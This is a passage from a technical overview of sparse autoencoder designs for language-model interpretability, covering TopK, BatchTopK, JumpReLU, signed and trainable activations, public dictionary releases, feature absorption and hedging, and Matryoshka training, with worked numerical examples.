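where TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss needs no sparsity term because the rule itself limits the number of active latents. In their code, Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU, in case fewer than k pre-activations are positive. With k = 4, for example, token B would otherwise have an activation of −0.5. This made no visible difference to training, since the k largest values are almost always positive at practical settings of k.

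The main convenience is that researchers can choose L0 directly instead of searching for a suitable λ.

TopK also removes the cause of shrinkage, since its loss doesn't penalize large activations. To check this, Gao and colleagues fixed the decoder of trained autoencoders and the set of active latents on each token, then searched for the activations that minimized squared error. The search tended to increase the activations in ReLU autoencoders, but in TopK autoencoders it changed them less and in no consistent direction. It noticeably reduced the error in both, so the TopK encoder's activations are not optimal, but they are not systematically too small.

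TopK acts as a threshold that changes from token to token. In the example, the threshold is between 0.4 and 1.2 for token A and between 0.1 and 0.2 for token B, so a pre-activation of 0.4 is too weak to activate a latent on A, while 0.2 is enough on B. Whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' pre-activations as well as its own, which matters to anyone trying to describe what the latent responds to.

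Training also adapts the dictionary to the chosen value of k. When Gao and colleagues changed k in trained autoencoders without retraining them, the reconstruction error kept falling for values slightly above the original k, then rose substantially. Adding a second reconstruction term with a larger k to the training loss, for instance loss(k) + loss(4k)/8, fixed this but made results at k itself slightly worse.

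In the same experiments, Gao and colleagues found that simply pruning weak activations sometimes improves a standard autoencoder, which the tests of the gated design had not settled. Training a ReLU autoencoder with a low L1 penalty and then applying TopK or a fixed threshold could work better than training with a penalty high enough to give the same L0.

### Keeping latents alive

A latent outside the top k on a token gets no gradient from the reconstruction error on that token. If it is outside the top k on every token, it stops learning, or "dies". Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died, which wasted computation and made the reconstructions much worse. They used two methods to prevent this.

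The simpler method initialises the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Each latent then starts by responding to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction, so activating it tends to reduce the error from the first training step. The two matrices can diverge afterwards.

The other method is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones have missed:

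1. Flag a latent as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error of the ordinary reconstruction, e = x − x̂.
3. Select the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and decode them into an estimate ê of that error.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the loss, multiplied by a small coefficient, typically 1/32.

For example, suppose the live latents leave an error of (0, 0.4), and a dead latent with direction (0, 1) has a pre-activation of 0.1. Then ê is (0, 0.1) and the auxiliary loss is 0.3², or 0.09, before scaling. Increasing the pre-activation towards 0.4 would reduce this loss, so training increases it until it is large enough for the latent to enter the top k. AuxK adds only about 10% to training compute, because it reuses the pre-activations the encoder has already computed.

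Gao and colleagues used both methods in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and reconstructed activations from GPT-4. Only 7% of its latents were dead, though that is still more than a million. In their ablations on GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, most of the improvement came from combining AuxK with the transpose initialisation.

### BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues noted that giving every token exactly k latents is probably not ideal, and suggested constraining the average instead. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) did this by ranking all the pre-activations in a training batch together. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The batches contained 4,096 tokens, so k = 32 allowed 131,072 active latents across the batch.

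Sharing the limit on active latents across a batch can reduce the error. Suppose that in the example the four dictionary directions are at right angles and the pre-activations are accurate. Dropping a latent then adds the square of its value to the error. TopK drops the 0.4 on token A, which adds 0.16, and keeps the 0.2 on token B, which would have added only 0.04. BatchTopK keeps the 0.4 and drops the 0.2, so its total error is 0.12 lower with the same average L0.

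Bussmann and colleagues found that a trained BatchTopK autoencoder activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The tokens with the fewest active latents were mostly the special tokens that mark the beginning of a text, where the model has not yet processed any of it. Apart from the selection rule, BatchTopK is trained in the same way as TopK, including the AuxK loss.

Competition within a batch would be awkward when the autoencoder is in use, because a token's description should not depend on unrelated text processed alongside it. If token A shared a batch with a token whose pre-activations were 2.0, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the four largest values would be 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2, and A would keep two latents instead of three. BatchTopK autoencoders avoid this at inference by switching to one global threshold, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability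 research, explains.

Bussmann and colleagues set the threshold by averaging the smallest positive activation kept in each of several batches. In the example, this smallest value is 0.4. If it were 0.6 in a second batch, the threshold averaged over the two would be 0.5, and the autoencoder would give the JumpReLU row of the table. Token A would lose its third latent, so the number of active latents at inference only approximately matches the training budget.

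The same switch to a fixed threshold works less well for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed threshold matched TopK only when it gave an L0 below the training value, and did worse above it. Adding the second reconstruction term with a larger k nearly removed this difference too.

### JumpReLU

A BatchTopK autoencoder has one threshold for all latents, which researchers estimate after training. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, instead gave each latent its own threshold and trained it along with the other parameters. The activation function is the one that a gated encoder with tied weights computes: a latent's activation is its pre-activation π where π exceeds the threshold θ, and zero elsewhere. The loss is simpler than the gated one:

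loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

This loss penalises L0 itself, so each active latent adds λ to the loss whether its activation is 0.6 or 60, and the penalty does not shrink activations.

Neither term of the loss gives the threshold a useful gradient, and the gates of a gated autoencoder have the same problem. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't change the loss, which jumps only when the threshold passes a pre-activation, such as the 0.9 on token B.

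Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this by considering the average loss over all text. A small increase in the threshold makes no difference to most tokens, but it switches the latent off on the few whose pre-activations were just above the old threshold. Averaged over enough tokens, these jumps add up to a smooth change. The gradient of the expected loss is

(average of 2θ d · (x − x̂) over tokens where π = θ, minus λ) × p(θ)

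Here d is the latent's decoder direction, and p(θ) is the density of its pre-activations at the threshold, which measures how many tokens a small change in the threshold would affect. The average is the extra reconstruction error from switching the latent off on those tokens, and λ is the resulting reduction in the penalty. If the extra error is larger than λ, the gradient is positive and training lowers the threshold.

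Almost no token has a pre-activation exactly equal to θ, so the average has to come from tokens nearby. For a batch of N tokens, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the estimate

1/(Nε) × sum of (2θ d · (x − x̂) − λ) over tokens where π is within ε/2 of θ

where ε is the width of a small window around the threshold. This is a kernel density estimate, a standard way of estimating a density from a finite sample.

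Suppose a single latent has direction 1 and its pre-activation equals the activation x. θ is 0.5, λ is 0.1 and ε is 0.2, so the window runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Of 1,000 tokens, five have x = 0.45, five have x = 0.55, and the rest fall outside the window.

- On the tokens at 0.55, the latent is active and the reconstruction is exact. Each contributes 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.
- On the tokens at 0.45, the latent is inactive and the error is 0.45. Each contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35.

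The sum is 1.25, and dividing it by 1,000 × 0.2 gives 0.00625. The gradient is positive, so the threshold should fall. Keeping a latent with an activation of 0.5 reduces the squared error by 0.25 and adds only 0.1 to the sparsity penalty. For a latent exactly at the threshold, the two amounts are equal when θ² = λ, which gives a threshold of about 0.32.

If the density is even across the window, the true gradient in this example is (0.25 − 0.1) × 0.05, or 0.0075. The estimate is too low because the window includes tokens some distance below the threshold. A narrower window would reduce this bias but include fewer tokens, making the estimate noisier. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that ε = 0.001 worked well across models and layers, after scaling the activations to a mean squared length of 1.

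Training software can produce this estimate as part of its normal gradient calculation. It runs the autoencoder forwards with the real jump, then works backwards to find the gradients. For the backward pass only, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the derivative of the jump with a substitute that is non-zero inside the window. This is called a straight-through estimator. They prove that the resulting gradient, averaged over the batch, is exactly the estimate above.

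In a JumpReLU autoencoder, the L0 penalty affects only the thresholds. The other parameters are trained only to reduce the reconstruction error, as in a TopK autoencoder. Training doesn't require sorting, a second pass through the decoder or an auxiliary loss.

With JumpReLU, researchers lose direct control over L0. To compare it with their own design at L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues had to find suitable penalties by trial and error. They used 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 for GPT-2 small but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 for Gemma 2 2B, so a penalty that suits one model may not suit another. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) largely removes this drawback by penalising the squared difference between the number of active latents and a chosen target, which pushes L0 towards the target from either side.

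### A common account of the rules

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK from the same problem. Given a fixed dictionary D and offset b, sparse coding means finding the code z that minimises

½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

where R is some measure of how far the code is from being sparse. A standard way to solve this is the proximal gradient method, which alternates between two operations. It changes z to reduce the reconstruction error, then applies a "proximal operator", which replaces the result u with the v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v). In other words, v stays close to u but accepts some change in return for a lower penalty.

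Starting from z = 0 and taking one full step, the method gives the proximal operator applied to Dᵀ(x − b). This already has the form of an encoder, namely a linear map followed by a simple function. Replacing Dᵀ and the offset with separately learned weights gives the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. The choice of R then determines the activation function:

- If R is the L1 norm and negative values are forbidden, each pre-activation u becomes u − λ, or zero if that is negative. This is a ReLU with a shift, which the encoder's bias can supply.
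- If R is the number of non-zero entries, keeping u avoids an error of u²/2 and costs λ. The operator therefore keeps u unchanged when it exceeds √(2λ), which is JumpReLU.
- If R allows any code with at most k non-zero entries and forbids all others, the operator is TopK.

With λ = 0.125, the JumpReLU threshold is √0.25, or 0.5, as in the table. For token A, JumpReLU keeps 3.0 and 1.2. The L1 version with the same λ gives 2.875, 1.075, 0.275 and 0.175, so it keeps two more latents and shrinks all four activations.

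*Priors in Time* (2025) extends this account to BatchTopK. Limiting the number of active latents is equivalent to applying a penalty λ for each active latent, with λ just high enough to meet the limit. TopK has a separate λ for each token, whereas BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. In the example, TopK needs a λ between 0.08 and 0.72 for token A and between 0.005 and 0.02 for token B. BatchTopK uses the same λ for both tokens, between 0.045 and 0.08.

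Zhu and colleagues say that this account explains why JumpReLU and TopK outperform ReLU, since both correspond to a direct limit or penalty on the number of active latents. It clarifies what each rule is optimal for, but when dictionary directions overlap, one step of the method only approximates the best code. Real encoders also differ from the derivation in other ways. For example, JumpReLU autoencoders learn a different threshold for each latent, while the derivation uses the same threshold for all of them.

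### Latents with a sign

All three derivations rule out negative activations. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because many concepts have two opposite ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. If a model represents such a concept along one axis, a non-negative code needs two latents with opposite directions for it. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k pre-activations furthest from zero, along with their signs. With k = 2, AbsTopK selects the same latents as before for token A, but for token B it keeps 0.9 and −0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.2.

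They trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on four language models of up to 4 billion parameters. In one pair of sentences that differed by a single word, an AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They also used latents to steer two of the models towards safer answers, then measured safety with HarmBench and general knowledge with MMLU. At two layers in each model, AbsTopK beat the better of the other two designs on both tests, by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, for instance, steering raised the HarmBench score from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 79.1 with JumpReLU and 78.2 with TopK.

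The comparison with JumpReLU is weak because Zhu and colleagues adjusted its thresholds by hand to reach different sparsity levels instead of learning them. Comparing dictionaries of equal width also favours AbsTopK, because each of its latents can be positive or negative and so can represent two opposite directions. An ordinary dictionary would need twice the width to represent as many.

Another, more basic objection to signed latents is that opposite directions need not have opposite meanings. In the two-feature example that Shi and colleagues use to explain superposition, a model stores two unrelated features as positive and negative values of one number because they rarely occur together. A non-negative dictionary can give each feature its own latent, whereas a signed latent could merge them again. Signed latents are more compact when a concept has two opposite poles, but someone has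 to check both ends of each latent before giving it a single name.

Zhu and colleagues left a signed version of JumpReLU to future work. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since proposed one, called Bi-Jump-ReLU, for anticorrelated features.

### A trainable activation function

Instead of choosing an activation function in advance, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, train it. Their function is a ratio of two polynomials, with negative outputs set to zero:

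f = C_out × ReLU(P(t)/Q(t)), where t = π/C_in

P has degree 9 and Q has degree 8. Q is always at least 1, so the function never divides by zero. All latents share the 18 coefficients and the two scaling factors, so the design adds only 20 numbers to an existing autoencoder.

Training starts from an existing trained dictionary. For a ReLU dictionary, setting P(t)/Q(t) to t reproduces the original exactly. For JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries, Yin and colleagues rescale the latents so that all their thresholds fall at the same point, then fit a steep curve to the jump. They then fine-tune the coefficients and all the weights together, holding L0 at its original value. A run takes at most about 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card, though matching L0 can require up to three more.

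For ReLU dictionaries, this reduced the squared error by 3.0% on GPT-2 small, 75.4% on Pythia-160m and 69.2% on Gemma-2-2B. Across five JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries, the reduction was between 0.9% and 13.3%. The two largest reductions came from dictionaries with an L0 of 501 and 1,272, far denser than those researchers usually try to interpret. The GPT-2 dictionary had an L0 of 51, and the share of its latents that were ever active fell from 100% to 92%.

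Some of these gains could come from the extra training alone, so Yin and colleagues repeated the procedure on Pythia-160m, keeping the activation function fixed and training only the weights. The table gives the squared error, multiplied by 100, for dictionaries with 4,096 latents.

| Starting dictionary | L0 | Original | Fine-tuned, function fixed | Fine-tuned, function trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
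| ReLU | about 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | about 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | about 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

For the ReLU dictionary, training the activation function accounted for 93% of the improvement. The learned function rose smoothly but steeply near zero, much like JumpReLU's built-in jump. The other two dictionaries had little left to gain. This suggests that a simple threshold already provides most of the benefit that any activation function shared by all latents could offer, at least at these levels of sparsity.

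Yin and colleagues checked only that simple classifiers trained on the latents were as accurate as those for the ReLU original (93.71% compared with 93.69%). They did not study whether the latents became easier to interpret.

### Which rules the public dictionaries use

Few researchers can afford to train autoencoders for every layer of a large model, so many rely on public collections. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024, with more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024). In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025).

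Gemma Scope 2 also uses JumpReLU. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, with target L0 values of 10 and 100, and four layers of each model have dictionaries of up to a million. McDougall and colleagues chose JumpReLU because they judged that it traded off sparsity and fidelity slightly better than other designs, and because its L0 penalty is easy to extend. They added a term that discourages latents from activating too often. They also took the transpose initialisation from other designs and combined JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. But they write that they are now less excited about research into new architectures than about using dictionaries to study real model behaviour.

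Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released TopK dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with k set to 50 or 100 and about 32,000 to 128,000 latents each. They used the AuxK loss with the same 1/32 coefficient as Gao and colleagues, and report that almost all the dictionaries ended training with a negligible number of dead latents.

Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse trained latents, hosts some smaller releases, including BatchTopK autoencoders for OpenAI's gpt-oss models and a Matryoshka dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 4 31B. Chanin contributed the Matryoshka dictionary (*Gemma 4 SAEs*).

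These collections also differ in how they prepare the activations, which makes their reported errors hard to compare. Some activations, especially those of the first token in a text, are far larger than the rest and can dominate a squared error. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to length 1, which gives the first token less weight. The Qwen team removed such outliers before training Qwen-Scope, but the release does not specify the cut-off they used. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares several of these collections, therefore had to try cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length.

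## Why do general concepts get lost, and what does Matryoshka training change?

Widening a dictionary lowers its reconstruction error, but it can also remove broad concepts that a smaller dictionary contained. Every design described so far limits either the number of active latents or the sum of their activations. Representing an input with narrow latents often takes fewer active latents, or a smaller sum, than representing it with general ones.

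*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) distinguishes three such failures. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a general one, as when separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a latent for punctuation marks. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but no longer activates on some of its examples. A latent for female names, for instance, stops activating on "Lily" once "Lily" has its own latent. Feature composition combines two independent properties in one latent, such as "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle".

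### What a narrower latent saves

Suppose that one in five tokens about mammals is about pigs, and that the model represents "mammal" and "pig" as separate features. If one latent matches each feature, pig tokens activate both latents and other mammal tokens activate one, for an average of 1.2 active latents per token. In absorption, the first latent instead stands for "mammal except pig", and the second latent's direction is the sum of the "mammal" and "pig" directions. Every token then activates exactly one latent, which lowers the average to 1.0, and the reconstructions are just as good.

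Splitting reaches the same average with a separate latent for each kind of mammal and none for mammals in general. Composition lowers the average further. For three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active. All three failures require extra latents for specific cases, so they tend to get worse as dictionaries get wider.

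*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves that an L1 penalty favours absorption. The proof uses a number δ from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On a pig token, the "mammal" latent has activation 1 − δ, and the "pig" latent's direction supplies the remaining δ of "mammal". The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the average sum of activations in the example is 1.2 − 0.2δ, so the penalty falls as absorption increases.

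In the proof, the "pig" direction can grow longer as it absorbs "mammal". The standard design fixes its length at 1, so the latent's activation must rise instead, from 1 to √2 (about 1.41). Full absorption then lowers the average sum only from 1.2 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.41, or 1.08. The reduction is smaller, but Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C2R* that it remains.

Splitting can be harmless. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L", and someone looking for either could easily find both. Absorption is harder to notice because a latent's strongest examples all fit its description, and the cases it misses don't appear among them. This matters most when a latent is meant to detect every case of something, such as deceptive behaviour.

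### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption using the first letter of a word, because it is a general concept with a known right answer. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and used the public Gemma Scope dictionaries to examine the model's activations on the new word.

One dictionary had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S", but on the word "short" it was inactive and a latent for "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the first latent's. But its activation was about five times as large as the first latent's usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent did. When the researchers removed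 the "starts with S" part of its direction beforehand, switching it off had no significant effect.

The full test looks for such cases systematically:

1. For each letter, train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the letter from the model's activations.
2. Find the latent that best predicts the letter. Add further latents as long as each raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Needing more than one latent is a sign of splitting.
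3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents is active.
4. For each of these words, estimate how much switching off each active latent would weaken the model's preference for the correct letter.
5. Count a case of absorption if one latent's effect exceeds every other latent's by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.

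The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. If the probe correctly classifies 500 words beginning with S and 25 of them pass the last step, the rate is 5%.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their test probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed concept, as well as partial absorption, in which the general latent stays weakly active. In one of their synthetic examples, a general latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when the specific feature was also present.

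The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token. The SAEBench version avoids this by checking how much the other latents contribute along the probe's direction, without switching anything off. Both versions cover only spelling, but *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts.

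### Why a gate or threshold does not help

Absorption occurs in the Gemma Scope dictionaries even though they use JumpReLU, so a learned threshold does not prevent it. Under full absorption, the encoder subtracts the "pig" direction from the "mammal" direction, so the "mammal" latent's pre-activation on a pig token is 1 − 1 = 0, which is below any positive threshold.

Each design's loss also still rewards absorption. A gated autoencoder has an L1 penalty on its gates, which absorption lowers as before. JumpReLU's penalty counts active latents, which rewards full absorption more strongly than an L1 penalty does. In the example, full absorption lowers the JumpReLU penalty per mammal token from 1.2λ to 1.0λ, or by 17%, compared with 10% for an L1 penalty with directions of fixed length. In TopK and BatchTopK, leaving "mammal" inactive frees a place for another latent that can reduce the error.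 Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a synthetic test of BatchTopK and in TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B.

However, training may not produce the solution that its objective rewards. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 synthetic training runs with near-perfect reconstruction. None recovered all the true features, but none learned the merged direction that the theory predicts either. Calculations like the one above therefore cannot establish what an autoencoder learns without measurements of trained ones.

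### Matryoshka training

Bussmann and colleagues changed the loss so that gaps in a general latent have a cost. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several prefixes of the dictionary, such as the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144 and so on up to the full width. Each prefix has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

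Here x̂₁ uses only the latents in the smallest prefix, and x̂ₙ uses the whole dictionary. An auxiliary term keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive, as in TopK training. The encoder runs only once per token, and the program adds the contribution of each further group of latents to the previous reconstruction. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls.

In the mammal example, suppose the smallest prefix contains only the "mammal" latent, the full dictionary contains both latents, and the two features have length 1 and are at right angles. On a pig token, the smallest prefix has a squared error of 1 if the "mammal" latent is active, because only "pig" is missing, and 2 if it is inactive, because both parts are missing. The full dictionary reconstructs the token perfectly either way. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on every pig token, and it lowers the total loss only if the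 freed place in the budget reduces the loss elsewhere by more than that.

The same pressure puts general concepts first. An early latent is part of every prefix, so a direction that is useful on many tokens reduces the loss most if it is near the start. Later latents belong only to the larger prefixes and can specialise without replacing the general ones.

Bussmann and colleagues observed this in a small model trained on children's stories. A standard dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the matching latent was not active on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had a separate latent for each name and a female-names latent that was active on both.

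Their main comparison used dictionaries of 65,536 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with five prefixes in the Matryoshka version. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for Matryoshka. BatchTopK used three latents on average to represent each first letter, while Matryoshka used one. Explained variance was 72% for BatchTopK and 70% for Matryoshka, and at higher L0 the language model predicted text about equally well from either design's reconstructions. Matryoshka took about 50% longer to train.

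Composition also decreased with Matryoshka training. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the decoder directions of each dictionary to test how well a few shared components could reconstruct them. For the widest dictionaries in this experiment, the smaller autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's directions but only 42% in Matryoshka's, which suggests that the Matryoshka latents shared less content.

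### Does the nesting impose a hierarchy?

Researchers choose the prefix sizes, so the resulting hierarchy might reflect their choices rather than the model's structure. Bussmann and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. Drawing the sizes at random during training gave similar results to fixing them, with slightly worse scores on some tests, so the exact sizes matter little. The number of prefixes affects the trade-off between loss recovered and absorption. Compared with five prefixes, three gave better loss recovered but more absorption, while ten gave slightly less absorption but much worse loss recovered.

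The nesting puts latents in order but doesn't assign them parents, so a specific latent can refine several general ones. This flexibility is useful, because Bussmann and colleagues found that some latents in their standard dictionaries for the story model were closely related to several broader ones.

But the order depends on how much each latent reduces the error, which is not the same as how general its meaning is. A broad concept that rarely occurs may come late, where the nesting protects it less. The nesting also doesn't protect latents in the same group from one another, because they always enter the reconstruction together, and the last group in the Gemma dictionaries contains more than half of all the latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats redundancy as a problem that Matryoshka training reduces but does not solve.

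*SAE++* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, raises a related objection. Every larger prefix reuses the early latents, so a badly learned early latent affects all of those prefixes. The paper proves that a design with separate directions at each level has a total error no larger than Matryoshka's if both make the same number of local errors. Whether they do has to be tested empirically.

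### Feature hedging

A more serious objection is that the smallest prefixes are narrow dictionaries, and *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features together.

The mammal example shows why. If there is only one latent and it points exactly along "mammal", the error is 1 on pig tokens, or 0.2 on average across all mammal tokens. Adding about 0.24 parts of "pig" to one part of "mammal" makes the reconstruction of other mammals slightly less accurate but lowers the average error to about 0.15. In a synthetic test with the same proportions, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one, close to the calculated 0.24. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because pigs are always mammals, so the tilted latent is active on the same tokens as before.

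Absorption comes from the sparsity limit and gets worse in wide dictionaries, whereas hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in narrow ones. To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained dictionaries and continued training. If a new latent represents a concept that an old latent had partly contained, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with a copy trained without the new latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions.

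Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but every dictionary tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, showed some. The smallest prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment had 2,048 latents, so Matryoshka training probably reduces absorption somewhat but adds hedging.

Absorption subtracts "pig" from the "mammal" latent's encoder direction, while hedging adds it. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each prefix's error its own weight to try to make these effects cancel. This worked almost perfectly in a synthetic case where three specific features were equally common. When their frequencies differed, no single weight could make the effects cancel for all three.

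On Gemma-2-2B, they gave the full dictionary a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by 0.75 for each successively smaller prefix, so the smallest of five had a weight of about 0.32. This version did better than both ordinary and equally weighted Matryoshka dictionaries on splitting and two other tests, and still had a low absorption rate. However, heavier weights on the small prefixes did better on a test of removing spurious correlations, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Bussmann and colleagues had also given the small prefixes less weight, in different proportions, and found that absorption got worse.

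### Other remedies

Jin and colleagues kept the ordinary dictionary and added a penalty called cross-sample consistency regularisation (C2R). It matches each latent with the latent whose decoder direction is most similar, then multiplies the sum of their activation norms by the squared cosine similarity of their directions, or by zero if the similarity is negative. A latent's activation norm is the square root of the sum of its squared activations over a batch.

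In a batch with 100 mammal tokens, 20 of them about pigs, separate mammal and pig latents have norms of √100 and √20, which add up to 14.5. With full absorption and directions of length 1, the norms are √80 and √40, which add up to 15.3. A penalty on the sum of these norms therefore favours separate latents, whereas an L1 penalty favours absorption.

Minimising the norms alone would still produce mild absorption, because their sum is lowest, at 14.1, when the "pig" latent takes over a third of the "mammal" component. The similarity factor corrects this because it is zero for directions at right angles and positive for directions that share a component. Jin and colleagues' proof covers only the norms and applies only when absorption exceeds a certain level, as it did in 88.1% of the absorbed pairs they examined.

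The comparison used Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 100, with five training runs for each design. In the table, a fidelity of 1 would mean the reconstructions leave the model's predictions unchanged. Overlap is the average cosine similarity between each latent's direction and the most similar direction among the other latents. OrtSAE, a 2025 design, penalises this similarity directly.

| Design | Fidelity | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | Overlap |
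|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.962 | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 |
| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 |
| C2R with BatchTopK | 0.963 | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 |

Matryoshka's absorption rate in these runs was about half of C2R's, although Jin and colleagues write that C2R had the best score. They also argue that Matryoshka trades reconstruction quality for its low rate, but the difference in fidelity is only 0.003. C2R had the least overlap, but its training penalises that similarity, so the score partly measures what the training optimised.

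Results on larger models were mixed. Matryoshka had slightly less absorption than C2R on Llama-3-8B (0.035 compared with 0.041), but C2R had less on Qwen3-8B, where even BatchTopK's rate was below 0.01. C2R has the practical advantage of working with other designs. Adding it to TopK, for example, lowered the absorption rate from 0.27 to 0.08.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes the training data instead, replacing random tokens with a fixed string to break up the co-occurrence patterns that encourage absorption. The paper reports less absorption on both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

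*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) also combines several reconstruction errors, but it nests the active latents on each token rather than the dictionary. Its method, HierarchicalTopK, reconstructs the activation from the largest latent, then from the two largest, and so on up to 128, and averages the errors. This extends Gao and colleagues' idea of training TopK with a second value of k. Computing the error at only every eighth value of k worked equally well.

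On Gemma-2 2B, one such dictionary explained at least as much variance at budgets of 32, 64 and 128 active latents as TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries trained separately for each budget. Its automated interpretability score was almost the same at 128 as at 32, whereas TopK and BatchTopK scored lower at 128.

Balagansky and colleagues did not measure absorption, and their loss may encourage it. When only one latent can be active, a "pig" latent that includes "mammal" reconstructs a pig token perfectly, whereas separate "pig" and "mammal" latents would each reconstruct only half of it. Matryoshka training avoids this because a latent's place in the dictionary is the same for every token, so a specific latent outside the smallest prefix cannot replace a general one inside it.

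## What changes when a dictionary is trained to imitate the model's computation?

The designs so far train a dictionary to rebuild activations. End-to-end dictionaries and transcoders instead imitate what the model computes from them.

### Variance the model barely uses

Like explained variance, squared error gives the most weight to high-variance directions, whether or not the model uses them. Suppose an activation has two components with variances of 9 and 1, and only the second has much effect on the next-token prediction. If a sparse code has room for only one, keeping the first minimizes the average squared error, because dropping it would add 9 and dropping the second adds only 1. The model then runs on a reconstruction that lacks the component with more effect on its prediction.

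In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained a standard dictionary and an end-to-end one on GPT-2 small's residual stream before layer 10, then plotted the directions of both on one map. One region held 593 latents from the standard dictionary and two from the end-to-end one. Some of these latents were interpretable, but they had no obvious common theme. They were alike in pointing away from the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most.

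This principal component points in almost exactly the same direction as the unusually large activation on the first token of a text. It hardly affects the model's predictions on later tokens. When the researchers replaced its value on every later token with its value from an unrelated token, the predictions changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the lowest of the first 30 principal components. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

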